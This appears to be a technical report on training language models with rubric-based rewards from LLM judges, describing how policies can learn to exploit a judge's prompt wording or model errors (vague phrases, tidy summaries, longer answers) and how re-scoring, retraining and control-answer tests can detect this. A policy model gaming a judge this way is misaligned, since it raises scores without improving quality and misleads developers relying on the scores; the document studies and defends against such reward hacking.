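# Testing whether a model trained on an LLM judge's scores has learned the judge's standard or the wording of its prompt

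## How a judge's scores train a model, and where the circularity arises

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a short program that compares a final number with the known solution or runs a set of tests. Nobody can write such a program for medical advice or for an explanation of a research field, so developers now commonly have a second language model grade the answers. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the model that grades it is called the *judge*, or in some papers the verifier. The judge works from a *rubric*, a list of written criteria for a good answer, often with a weight on each.

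When training goes as intended, the score rises, but the rise can have different causes. The policy may have learned the *judge's standard*, the property of answers that the judge is meant to reward. It may instead have found words and formats that happen to score well under these particular instructions, or it may be exploiting the judge model's mistakes. The training curve can look the same in each case.

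Training on written criteria predates rubric-based rewards. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), from Anthropic, trained a harmless assistant on AI feedback guided by a short list of principles, with no human labels for harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) showed that hard optimisation against a learned reward model first raises and then lowers the score from a "gold" model that stands in for human annotators. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) then turned prompt-specific rubrics into a training reward. A language model used reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of roughly 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, and a judge scored the policy against those criteria.

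In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues call this a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data for such tasks. Sometimes the rubric supplies only part of the reward. In *DeepRubric* (2026), which trains agents that search for material and write reports, the rubric score makes up half the reward, and format, citations and search behaviour make up the rest. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list further uses in models that handle images and sound.

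### One turn of the training loop

The medical experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the training loop. One turn works as follows.

1. The training program draws a question from a pool of 12,519 medical prompts and passes it to the policy, a model with seven billion parameters.
2. The policy writes sixteen answers to the same question. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ in content, length and layout.
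3. For each answer the program assembles a *judge prompt*: fixed instructions with worked examples, the question, the answer and the rubric for that question. The judge returns a short explanation and a verdict, met or not met, for every criterion.
4. A formula combines the verdicts and the weights into one number between 0 and 1.
5. An algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, compares the sixteen numbers. It adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers above the group's average become more probable and answers below it less so.

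The run goes through the pool five times, for about a million judged answers, so the price of the judge matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues trained against a small judge and used a stronger one only for a check every twenty steps, because the stronger one cost twenty times as much.

Small details of the judge prompt can change a verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues instruct the judge to pass a criterion only if every part of it holds, but if the criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer need not cover all the examples. Removing "such as" from a criterion can therefore change the same answer from a pass to a fail.

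### From verdicts to a reward

Some criteria describe things a good answer does and carry positive weights. Others describe faults and carry negative ones. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

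An answer earns a criterion's weight by doing what the criterion describes or, if the weight is negative, earns its absolute value by avoiding the fault described. Dividing the points earned by the total available keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A user reports a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck. The rubric has three criteria:

- tells the user to seek emergency care now (weight +5)
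- names warning signs to watch for, such as fever or confusion (weight +3)
- states a diagnosis as certain (weight −2)

The absolute values of the weights add up to 10. Suppose the policy writes only four answers. Answer A sends the user to hospital and adds a vague line about watching for "other symptoms". Answer B sends the user to hospital, mentions fever and confusion, and states that this is meningitis. Answer C is the same as B but leaves the diagnosis open. Answer D recommends rest and a painkiller.

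| Answer | Emergency care (+5) | Warning signs (+3) | Certain diagnosis (−2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | not met | not met | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| B | met | met | met | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| C | met | met | not met | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| D | not met | not met | not met | 0.2 | −1.61 |

Answer D gets 0.2 for dangerous advice because it avoids the one fault on the list. An empty page would get the same.

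The last column is what GRPO works with. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper alternative to methods that train a second network to predict how well an answer ought to score. GRPO uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The mean in the example is 0.675 and the standard deviation about 0.295. GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every token in it (tokens are the word fragments that the model writes one at a time) and shifts their probabilities up or down accordingly. Clipping removes the gain from moving a token's probability too far in one update, and a penalty holds the policy near a reference copy of itself.

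If the judge mistakenly accepts "other symptoms" as naming warning signs, answer A gets 1.0. A's advantage rises from 0.08 to 0.76 while C's falls from 1.10 to 0.76, so the update reinforces the vague line as strongly as the useful one. One such mistake among a million verdicts does little harm. But if the judge makes it every time, the policy can earn credit with the same vague line on every question whose rubric asks for warning signs.

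### What reaches the policy

In the usual setup, the policy's input does not include the judge prompt. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues give the policy only the user's message, with no system instruction or criteria. The policy also doesn't receive the judge's explanations or separate verdicts. The only feedback is one number per answer, which applies to the whole answer, including sentences that had no effect on the score.

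The policy therefore cannot learn the wording of the judge prompt as text. Two judge prompts with different wording would produce the same updates if they gave the same scores to the same sampled answers. But the policy can learn how the wording affects scores, through trial and error. Any feature that regularly raises an answer's score above the others in its group becomes more common, whether or not a criterion mentions it. Some of these will be *surface features*, meaning a word, format, length or position that can change a score without changing how well the answer meets the standard. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. Criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many rubrics, so a habit that satisfies one of them raises scores on all those prompts.

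One exception is the training method in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which also generates answers while the policy can see the rubric and compares them with answers to the question alone. A policy trained this way could pick up the rubric's phrases by reading them, so their appearance in its answers would need a different explanation than in a policy that never saw the rubric.

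### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ under a rubric $\mathcal R$ as a sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y,\mathcal R)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon.$$

The first part, $r_{\text{true}}$, is how well the answer does the job. The second, $B$, is everything other than quality that systematically moves the score, such as a preference for length, flattery or self-praise. The third is noise, which would change if the same judge read the same answer again. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, or while lowering that quality. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

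Noise in the judge's scores distorts comparisons between answers in the same group. If a group's sixteen answers are about equally good, their scores differ mostly by chance, and dividing by the small standard deviation turns those differences into advantages as large as those produced by real differences in quality. To reduce this noise, *RAR²* (2026) collects several verdicts on each criterion, uses them to estimate how reliable the criterion is, and drops unreliable criteria. Over a long training run, this kind of noise mostly averages out because it favours no particular kind of answer.

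The judge's bias $B$ does not average out, but it steers training only when it differs between answers to the same question. If the judge adds 0.1 to every answer's score, the group mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. Similarly, a preference for bulleted summaries has no effect while no answer has one. Once one answer in sixteen does, the bias raises that answer's advantage. After enough updates, all sixteen answers have the summary and the bias no longer affects their advantages. The model keeps the habit because nothing in the reward now works against it.

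The equation is only bookkeeping, and $B$ comes partly from the judge prompt, as with the "such as" exception, and partly from the judge model itself. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on the same medical and scientific rubric data with five different judges. The trained models' scores differed substantially, so the rubrics alone did not determine what the policies learned. The differences probably arose both because some judges understood the criteria better and because some were harder to fool.

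Researchers cannot measure $r_{\text{true}}$ for open-ended answers. If they could, they would train on it instead of using a judge. Wang and colleagues work around this in experiments by adding a bias of known size to a judge, so they can track the policy as it learns the bias. A developer with an ordinary judge has only $J$ to work with.

### Why new questions do not help

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the average score rises by 0.20 over a training run, with noise averaged out. The whole increase could come from quality or from bias, or quality could have fallen by 0.10 while bias grew by 0.30. The score measures only the sum of the two changes, so a longer run or a larger sample makes the 0.20 more precise without separating them.

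The standard precaution in machine learning is to test on questions that the model has not trained on. If the score also rises on these questions, the policy has not merely memorised good answers to the old ones. For mathematics problems this test is nearly sufficient, because the correct answer to a new problem does not depend on the training. A judge, however, applies the same scoring rule to the new questions as it did in training. If it scores a habit too highly on the training questions, and the habit is general enough, it will score that habit too highly on the new questions too. The rise then shows that the policy has learned something general, which may be a general way of getting high scores from this judge.

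In practice, a training judge's score can keep rising after other judges' scores have stopped. Yang and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts outside the training data, with rubrics written by physicians. The training judge's score climbed to 72%. When a stronger judge from another model family graded the same answers, the score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined. The new prompts and criteria did not expose the problem until a different judge applied them. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise found that the training judge's score on unseen prompts kept rising after an outside panel's score had levelled off. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and Yang and colleagues concede that its errors might change as the policy changes. Both judges' scores did rise together until about step 240, which is encouraging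 for the method because real improvement would produce the same pattern.

*Judge circularity*, this report's term for a fault with no established name, is using the same judge, or one that shares its errors, both to train a policy and to show that the training worked. The simplest form, with the same judge in both roles, is fairly common. In *MatrixReward* (2026), for example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B supplies the reward during training and judges all four benchmarks in the evaluation. The comparison is fair in the sense that every method trains with that judge, but a method that is better at finding the judge's weak spots would also come out ahead.

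Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini both to give the rewards and to grade the policies on the medical benchmark HealthBench. They had a partial check on this circularity because they tested their science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with fixed answers. There, the rubric-trained policy beat the one trained on a judge's plain 1–10 ratings by up to 7% in relative terms, a gain that cannot come from GPT-4o-mini's bias toward a style of answer. The corresponding figure on HealthBench was up to 31%, but the two benchmarks cover different subjects and kinds of task, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure how much the judge inflated the larger one.

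Changing to another judge helps less if the new judge comes from the same model family as the old one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a rubric-trained policy with the untrained model on physician criteria. The trained policy scored 8.2 points lower under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, and 28.1 points lower under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is not. The share of criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5% on the untrained model's answers to between 44% and 46% after training, in three separate runs. Training had moved the policy towards answers on which the two judges disagree, and a developer who used only Doubao-lite would have recorded a modest loss.

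*DeepSeek-V4* describes the extreme case, in which the policy network is also the judge and training improves its answering and its judging together. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe lists a preference for one's own output among the known biases of language-model judges, which is a concern here because the network scores its own answers. DeepSeek says it uses a minimal set of human annotations and reports that the scoring is highly robust.

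## What a test must tell apart, and how to design one

To find out why a judge's score rose, a researcher can change part of the scoring and check whether the rise remains. How to interpret the result depends on what changed, so it helps to write down beforehand which result to expect under each explanation.

### Three explanations and their predictions

In the headache example, a policy that has learned the judge's standard tells people which warning signs matter. A policy that has learned features of this judge prompt may put "warning signs" in a heading, because the rubric uses that phrase for what an answer should include, and the judge then passes the answer regardless of what is under the heading. A policy that has learned errors of this judge model may write confident medical sentences, which this judge tends to accept as true however the rubric is worded.

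The table gives the prediction of each explanation for the gain from training, meaning the trained model's average score minus the untrained model's.

| Change to the scoring | Standard learned | Prompt features learned | Judge-model errors learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge model, reworded judge prompt | gain stays | gain shrinks | gain stays |
| New judge model, original judge prompt | gain stays | gain stays or shrinks | gain shrinks |
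| New judge model, reworded judge prompt | gain stays | gain shrinks | gain shrinks |
| Evidence from outside any judge, such as a test with fixed answers | gain appears there too | no gain | no gain |

The table describes pure cases, and most real gains are probably mixtures. The "standard learned" column also assumes that the new wording means the same as the old and that the new judge is competent. Even so, the table shows that rewording the prompt, a common shortcut, cannot by itself separate a learned standard from learned judge errors, because the gain should remain in both cases.

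The uncertain entry, "stays or shrinks", arises because a new judge model may react to the original wording just as the old one did. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) fit a model that separates the two possibilities. Their judges compare two candidate answers, A and B, under an original judge prompt and under changed conditions, such as a stricter rubric or a swapped answer order. For item $i$, judge $j$ and condition $c$, the log-odds that the judge prefers A are

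$$\text{logit}(p_{ijc})=a_j q_i+b_j+\delta_c+\kappa_{jc}+\epsilon_{ijc}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the panel's common preference on the item, $a_j$ is how strongly judge $j$ follows it, $b_j$ is that judge's general lean towards A, and $\epsilon_{ijc}$ is noise. The shift $\delta_c$ is the changed condition's effect on every judge, and $\kappa_{jc}$ is the extra shift in judge $j$ alone. If a policy has exploited a phrase that sways all judges alike, the phrase will sway a new judge model too, and only a new prompt wording will expose the problem. If the phrase works on one judge only, changing either the judge or the wording will expose it, and "prompt features" can no longer be clearly separated from "judge errors". The common preference $q_i$ is only a consensus, and Ba and colleagues warn that judges with similar training may agree for the same wrong reason.

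Researchers often change several things at once. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a 2026 paper, states that a training rubric's own score does not by itself show whether the policy improved. In its check, two judges from different model families rate answers from 1 to 10, with a reference answer but without the rubric. The gains persisted, which is evidence against the policy having learned only a habit tied to the rubric's wording or exploited an error peculiar to the training judge. A bias shared by all these judges, such as a preference for longer answers, could still have produced the result. If the gains had vanished, the check could not have shown whether the change of judge, the missing rubric or the reference answer was responsible. Changing one thing at a time requires more comparisons, but it locates the cause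 of a failure.

### Re-scoring and retraining

In a *re-scoring test*, the researcher saves the untrained and trained models' answers to the same questions, then scores them again with a changed judge prompt or another judge. Since the answers stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the judging. With 1,000 questions, this takes 2,000 further judgements, compared with about a million in a training run like the medical one described earlier.

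Re-scoring saved answers with a different judge prompt cannot show what a policy would have learned by training under that prompt. For example, a policy might open every answer with a bulleted summary, and the judge might give the summary less credit under a reworded prompt. A policy trained under the reworded prompt might still have learned to open with a summary, only more slowly. Two prompts can also give all the saved answers similar scores and still produce different policies, because each training run goes on to generate answers that are not among the saved ones.

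A *retraining test* trains the policy again under a changed judge prompt and compares the resulting behaviour. If a habit returns under every wording but not with another judge model, the original judge model's errors are the more likely source. If it appears under some wordings but not others, the policy learned it from the prompt. A habit that returns under every wording and every judge may reflect the standard, or a bias common to all the judges.

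The comparison needs a *reference judge*, a judge or panel that takes no part in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) varies how the training judge is asked for its verdicts, trains policies under each version, and has GPT-OSS-120B grade all of them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares small training judges that reason before scoring with ones that don't. Every policy eventually earned very high rewards from its own training judge. The reference judge's scores fell very low for policies trained with non-reasoning judges. Scores for policies trained with reasoning judges peaked higher and fell less, but they also declined as training went on.

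Mahmoud and colleagues likewise trained one set of policies against GPT-4o-mini and another against the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong judge it was still rising at the last checkpoint. The judge-error explanation predicts this difference. The strong judge also made errors. Of the criteria it newly marked as passed during training, the reference panel rejected 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, weighted by the rubric. But these shares did not rise during training, so the policies had apparently not learned to seek out the errors.

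Policies trained on different judges can get similar average scores and still behave differently. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports a retraining test with three training judges, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same rubrics, starting model and settings. The policies were comparable in quality, although the evaluation judge was also Sonnet 4.6, so only one of them was evaluated by the judge it was trained on. However, the Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers during training, and more of that policy's outputs reached the maximum length. A retraining test should therefore record length, layout and content as well as the score.

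The other difficulty with retraining is that two runs under the same judge prompt also produce different models by chance. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by training small models in pairs, using judges that differ only in which animal they prefer. Both runs in a pair start from the same weights and use the same set of prompts, and Kim and Choi measure the difference between them. This removes changes common to both runs, such as learning the required format. The spread of these shared changes was 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the signal, so comparing unpaired runs would probably have hidden it. Even with pairing, they ran 8 to 28 pairs per condition. Few developers can afford that many training runs of a large model, and a single retrained policy is weak evidence about the effect of a small change in wording.

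### The difference of gains

For a re-scoring test, the basic estimate compares two gains. Write $\bar J_0$ for the average score under the original judge prompt and $\bar J_1$ for the average under the changed one. Then

$$D=\big[\bar J_0(\text{trained})-\bar J_0(\text{base})\big]-\big[\bar J_1(\text{trained})-\bar J_1(\text{base})\big].$$

Suppose the base model scores 0.50 and the trained model 0.80 under the judge's original prompt, and they score 0.48 and 0.60 under the changed prompt.

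| | Base | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge prompt | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Changed judge prompt | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The difference $D$ is 0.18, so 60% of the original gain depends on the change. The trained model's score alone drops by 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, but 0.02 of that drop also occurs in the base model because the changed prompt is stricter in general, so that part isn't evidence about what training did.

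The remaining 0.12 is not a measure of real improvement. In the equation of Wang and colleagues, true quality does not depend on the judge prompt, so it cancels out of $D$ (leaving noise aside):

$$D=\Delta B_0-\Delta B_1,$$

where $\Delta B_0$ and $\Delta B_1$ are the changes in bias over training under the original and the changed prompt. The 0.12 could be all quality, or it could be all bias that both prompts happen to share. By the same formula, $D$ is negative if the changed scoring has a bias that favours the trained model more.

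$D$ is sometimes negative. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improves an agent by rewriting its instructions, without reinforcement learning, but $D$ is calculated the same way. On twelve held-out tasks, the gain was 0.069 under a judge from the original model family and 0.129 under Claude Opus 4.8, so $D$ is −0.060. Where the judges disagreed, the original was more lenient. It may have scored the early answers too high, leaving less room for a gain.

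*How2Everything* (2026), which uses how-to procedures from the web to evaluate and improve language models, reports gains for three policies under the training judge and two outside judges. This comparison changes the judge itself, not just the wording of its prompt.

| Policy | Training judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.23 points (44%) | +9.15 (34%) | +9.17 (59%) |
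| Qwen3-8B | +10.10 (26%) | +8.76 (27%) | +8.03 (40%) |
| Olmo-3-7B | +10.58 (39%) | +11.09 (54%) | +6.77 (50%) |

For Qwen3-4B, $D$ is about 4 points against either outside judge, or roughly 31% of the original gain. The relative gain, however, is larger on Gemini's scores than on the training judge's, because Gemini's started lower (15.66 versus 30.29). For Olmo, $D$ is 3.81 against Gemini and −0.51 against GPT-5. All nine gains are positive, which is good evidence that the policies did not merely learn one judge's quirks. It is much less certain how much of each gain is specific to the training judge, since a point on one judge's scale need not equal a point on another's.

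### Known-good control answers

The same difficulty arises when only the prompt changes. A reworded prompt may make the judge worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Every measured gain then shrinks, even one that comes entirely from better quality. If the judge gave every answer the same score, the whole 0.30 would count as $D$.

Control answers can detect this. The researcher takes answers that human judgment or other evidence independent of the judge has shown to be good, matches them with answers that contain known faults, and scores both sets under both prompts. Suppose the gap between good and faulty answers is 0.50 under the original prompt and 0.20 under the changed one. The changed prompt then shows only 40% of a known difference. If it shrinks the model's gain in the same proportion, a gain of 0.30 becomes 0.12, as in the example, so the loss of discrimination could account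 for the whole drop of 0.18. If the gap had stayed at 0.50, loss of discrimination would not explain the drop, and the drop would be evidence that the gain depended on the original wording.

As a rough correction, the researcher can multiply the gain under the changed prompt by the ratio of the two gaps before subtracting. In the example, the ratio is 2.5 and the corrected $D$ is zero. The correction assumes that the changed prompt shrinks all score differences by the same factor, so the controls should resemble the policy's answers in subject, length and range of quality.

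A judge can give stable verdicts and still miss changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence allowed. They measured *invariance*, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after an edit that should not matter, and *sensitivity*, the share that changed after an edit that should change the verdict. Average invariance was 0.945 but average sensitivity was 0.319, so a test with only harmless edits would have made these judges look reliable. Changing the format flipped 2.9% of verdicts, while deleting a hedge, which makes the claim stronger than the evidence, flipped only 21%.

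*Judge Reliability Harness*, a software library from Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, generates both sorts of test. It reformats, paraphrases and lengthens answers, and produces answers whose correct label is reversed. None of the four judges in their experiments was reliable on all four benchmarks.

A developer without labelled controls can still count ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures how often two answers to the same question receive identical rewards, and how often all the answers in a group do. If ties become much more common under the changed prompt, the developer should expect a smaller gain. A low tie rate is only weak evidence that the scores are informative, because random scores also break ties.

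The test itself also needs a control. A researcher can run it on a policy known to have learned one of the biases that Wang and colleagues planted. If the test misses that bias, a negative result on an ordinary policy is weak evidence that the policy has learned no such bias.

### Did the meaning stay the same?

Re-scoring also goes wrong if a supposedly harmless edit changes what the answer or the rubric means. Chen and colleagues had a language model pad sentences with filler such as "as is well known", which added claims that the evidence did not support. In an initial batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators saw a change in the strength of the claim in 67.4% of cases. Rewriting the model's instructions three times did not fix the problem. An automatic filter for such phrases cut the figure to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed so often about added detail that Chen and colleagues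 left both kinds of lengthening edit out of the results.

The Evaluator Stress Test includes this audit. It perturbs features that should not affect the score, checks whether each perturbation preserved the meaning, and uses the change in the judge's score to separate gains in content from gains that depend on the perturbed feature. It grew out of Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, and its evaluation on language models uses 1,200 human-annotated cases.

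The original detectors worked on games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. On 2,156 episodes with expert labels, 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were real reward hacking (precision), and they found 81.7% of the real cases (recall). Shihab and colleagues labelled another 13,091 episodes by a vote of the detectors, and left them out of these figures because the detectors would have been tested against their own labels. The figures don't carry over to judges of open-ended answers. One of the detectors compares the reward with a true objective, such as whether the player finished the game, and no comparable record exists for most medical advice. Precision would also fall wherever hacking is rarer than in the expert-labelled sample.

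### The noise floor

Because judges' verdicts are noisy, a test of wording has to show more change than repetition alone produces.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often 25 judges gave the same answer when an instruction was repeated and when it was reworded. Across 880 items, the judges decided whether a statement was true, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, or picked the more relevant of two passages or the better of two responses. Each judge received each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. In one pair, the first wording asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate". The result for each judge is its rate of agreement across the two wordings minus its rate of agreement across repeats of the same wording.

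Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 0.181 on coherence, 0.057 on factual statements, 0.045 on responses and 0.034 on passages. Seven of the 25 judges came from one vendor and probably share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by vendor before testing whether the losses exceeded 0.02, the smallest loss they consider practically meaningful. Only the losses on coherence and factual statements passed this test. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, which gives judges more neighbouring scores to shift to. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. This is a modest argument for using met-or-not-met criteria rather than a single graded score in rubric training.

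The subtraction can also mislead when a judge is inconsistent even under the same wording. Llama3-8B repeated all its coherence ratings but kept only 66.8% of them after rewording, a loss of 33.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 5.4 points, but it agreed with its own repeats just 67% of the time, so it had less agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion where repeat agreement is below 90%. They also acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether the two instructions in each pair require the same judgement. And they measure only stability, so a judge that is wrong in the same way under both wordings gets a perfect score.

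Small numbers of repeats cause a further error. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a judge byte-identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per prompt, the usual estimate still came to 0.0406. This happens because a handful of random verdicts under one label never matches a handful under another exactly. The estimate here is the average squared distance between each prompt's verdict frequencies and the overall frequencies. With $K$ prompts, both answer orders and $R$ calls for each combination, chance inflates it by

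$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}},$$

where $U_{\text{call}}$ is the probability that two calls with the same prompt and order disagree, averaged over the combinations. After the correction the estimate for identical prompts was −0.0053, close to the true zero. On another panel the correction reversed the order of two judges: Qwen3.6 had looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3 and turned out to be less so.

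Setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero removes most of the randomness but not the effect of wording. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006. The uncorrected estimate of the wording effect stayed at 0.0546, while the estimate corrected for chance disagreement rose from 0.011 to 0.054. At temperature 1, about four-fifths of the apparent wording effect was chance. At zero, almost all of it was real, because each prompt now gave nearly the same verdict on every call, and those verdicts differed between prompts.

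These studies count changed verdicts, whereas $D$ compares average scores, in which upward and downward flips partly cancel. A developer therefore needs to measure a noise floor for $D$ itself. The simplest way is to score the saved answers several times under the unchanged prompt and compute $D$ between those passes. The developer can also compute $D$ for a few rewordings that people have checked for equivalent meaning, to see how much it moves under harmless changes. A suspicious change in wording should produce a clearly larger $D$ than either the repeated passes or the harmless rewordings.

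### A comparison that changes two things

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge and tested it on 81 held-out prompts. They then repeated the evaluation with GPT-5.4-mini.

| | Base | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash (training judge) | 0.756 | 0.795 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.772 | 0.795 | 0.023 |

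GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers, so the answers and the judge changed together. $D$ comes to 0.016, about 40% of the gain, but that share can't be attributed to the training judge alone. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the comparison "does not isolate judge coupling", meaning how far the gain depends on the training judge. The trained model has the same average in both rows, so the whole difference comes from the base model, whose new answers may have been slightly better by chance.

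The trained model was also selected as the best of ten checkpoints on those same 81 prompts, and the best of ten noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Fresh answers would then show a smaller gain even if Gemini-3-Flash graded them again. The gain under GPT-5.4-mini is also uncertain enough to be statistically compatible with zero.

Having GPT-5.4-mini grade the original 162 answers would have separated the judge's effect on the scores from the effect of the answers. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring the gain on another would have removed the selection bias from the measured gain. All the judging in the training run cost $12, so neither check would have cost much.

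## Changing the order of criteria and the structure of the rubric

Reordering the criteria is the mildest change that a re-scoring test can make to a rubric. It keeps every word of the judge prompt, so it seldom alters the meaning, whereas a paraphrase easily can. One exception is a criterion that refers to "the point above". A judge that applies a standard should give an answer the same score whichever criterion comes first, but many judges do not, even when the answers come from models that were never trained against them. Score changes after reordering are therefore common, and only a comparison of the base and trained policies can show whether training contributed to them.

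### The procedure

The re-scoring test makes one of four changes at a time.

1. Shuffle the criteria. In the headache rubric, the criterion about a certain diagnosis might come first and emergency care last.
2. Rotate the score options. If the judge chooses from a list of described scores, the list can begin at 3 or run backwards, with each description still attached to its number. If there are only two options, "not met" goes before "met".
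3. Split the rubric. If the training judge read all the criteria in one call, the test sends each criterion in a call of its own.
4. Merge the calls. If the training judge took one criterion at a time, the test puts all of them into one prompt.

The formula that turns verdicts into a reward stays the same throughout. For each question, the criteria should be in the same new order when the judge scores the base and trained models' answers. Otherwise, random differences in order would contribute to the difference between their scores.

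*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses two further variants. In one, the judge scores a criterion in a small set and again in a larger set that includes the small one. The other adds criteria written for an unrelated conversation. The added criteria should not affect the original verdicts, so any change they cause is a fault of the judge.

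### Rotating the score options

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tests six open-weight judges, two each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The 2,816 items come from four datasets. MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench contain chatbot answers, HANNA contains stories rated on six criteria, and SummEval contains news summaries rated on four. HANNA and SummEval also have human ratings.

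A preference for a position is hard to see in ordinary scores. If a judge gives most answers a 4, and the 4 is always fourth in the list, the judge may be responding to the description or to the place. Xu and colleagues separate the two with a *balanced permutation*, a set of orderings in which each score occupies each place equally often. A five-point scale needs ten:

| Direction | Orderings |
|---|---|
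| Forward | 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123, 51234 |
| Backward | 54321, 43215, 32154, 21543, 15432 |

If an answer deserves a 4, the correct option comes first in two of the ten prompts (45123 and 43215), second in two others, and so on. So a judge that responds only to the descriptions will choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the answers.

The SummEval results show how much the judges differ. The last two columns cover the ranking of answers and the order of criteria, which are discussed below.

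| Judge | Chose first option | Chose last option | Top-ranked answer changed | Largest shift from criterion order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 41.0% | 0.39 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 38.2% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 38.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 26.0% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 36.0% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 33.2% | 0.61 |

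GPT-OSS-20B favours the first option and Gemma-3-27B the last, while GPT-OSS-120B is nearly even. All six judge models received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias comes from the model, not the layout. Each model's direction was mostly the same across datasets, although Gemma-3-12B favoured the last option on three datasets and the first on Vicuna-Bench.

Xu and colleagues found that instructions did little to reduce the bias. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options left 99% of it, and asking for a step-by-step check left 92%. Rewriting the list as prose made the bias about a fifth stronger. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, helped most, leaving 66%. Changing the sampling temperature made no difference.

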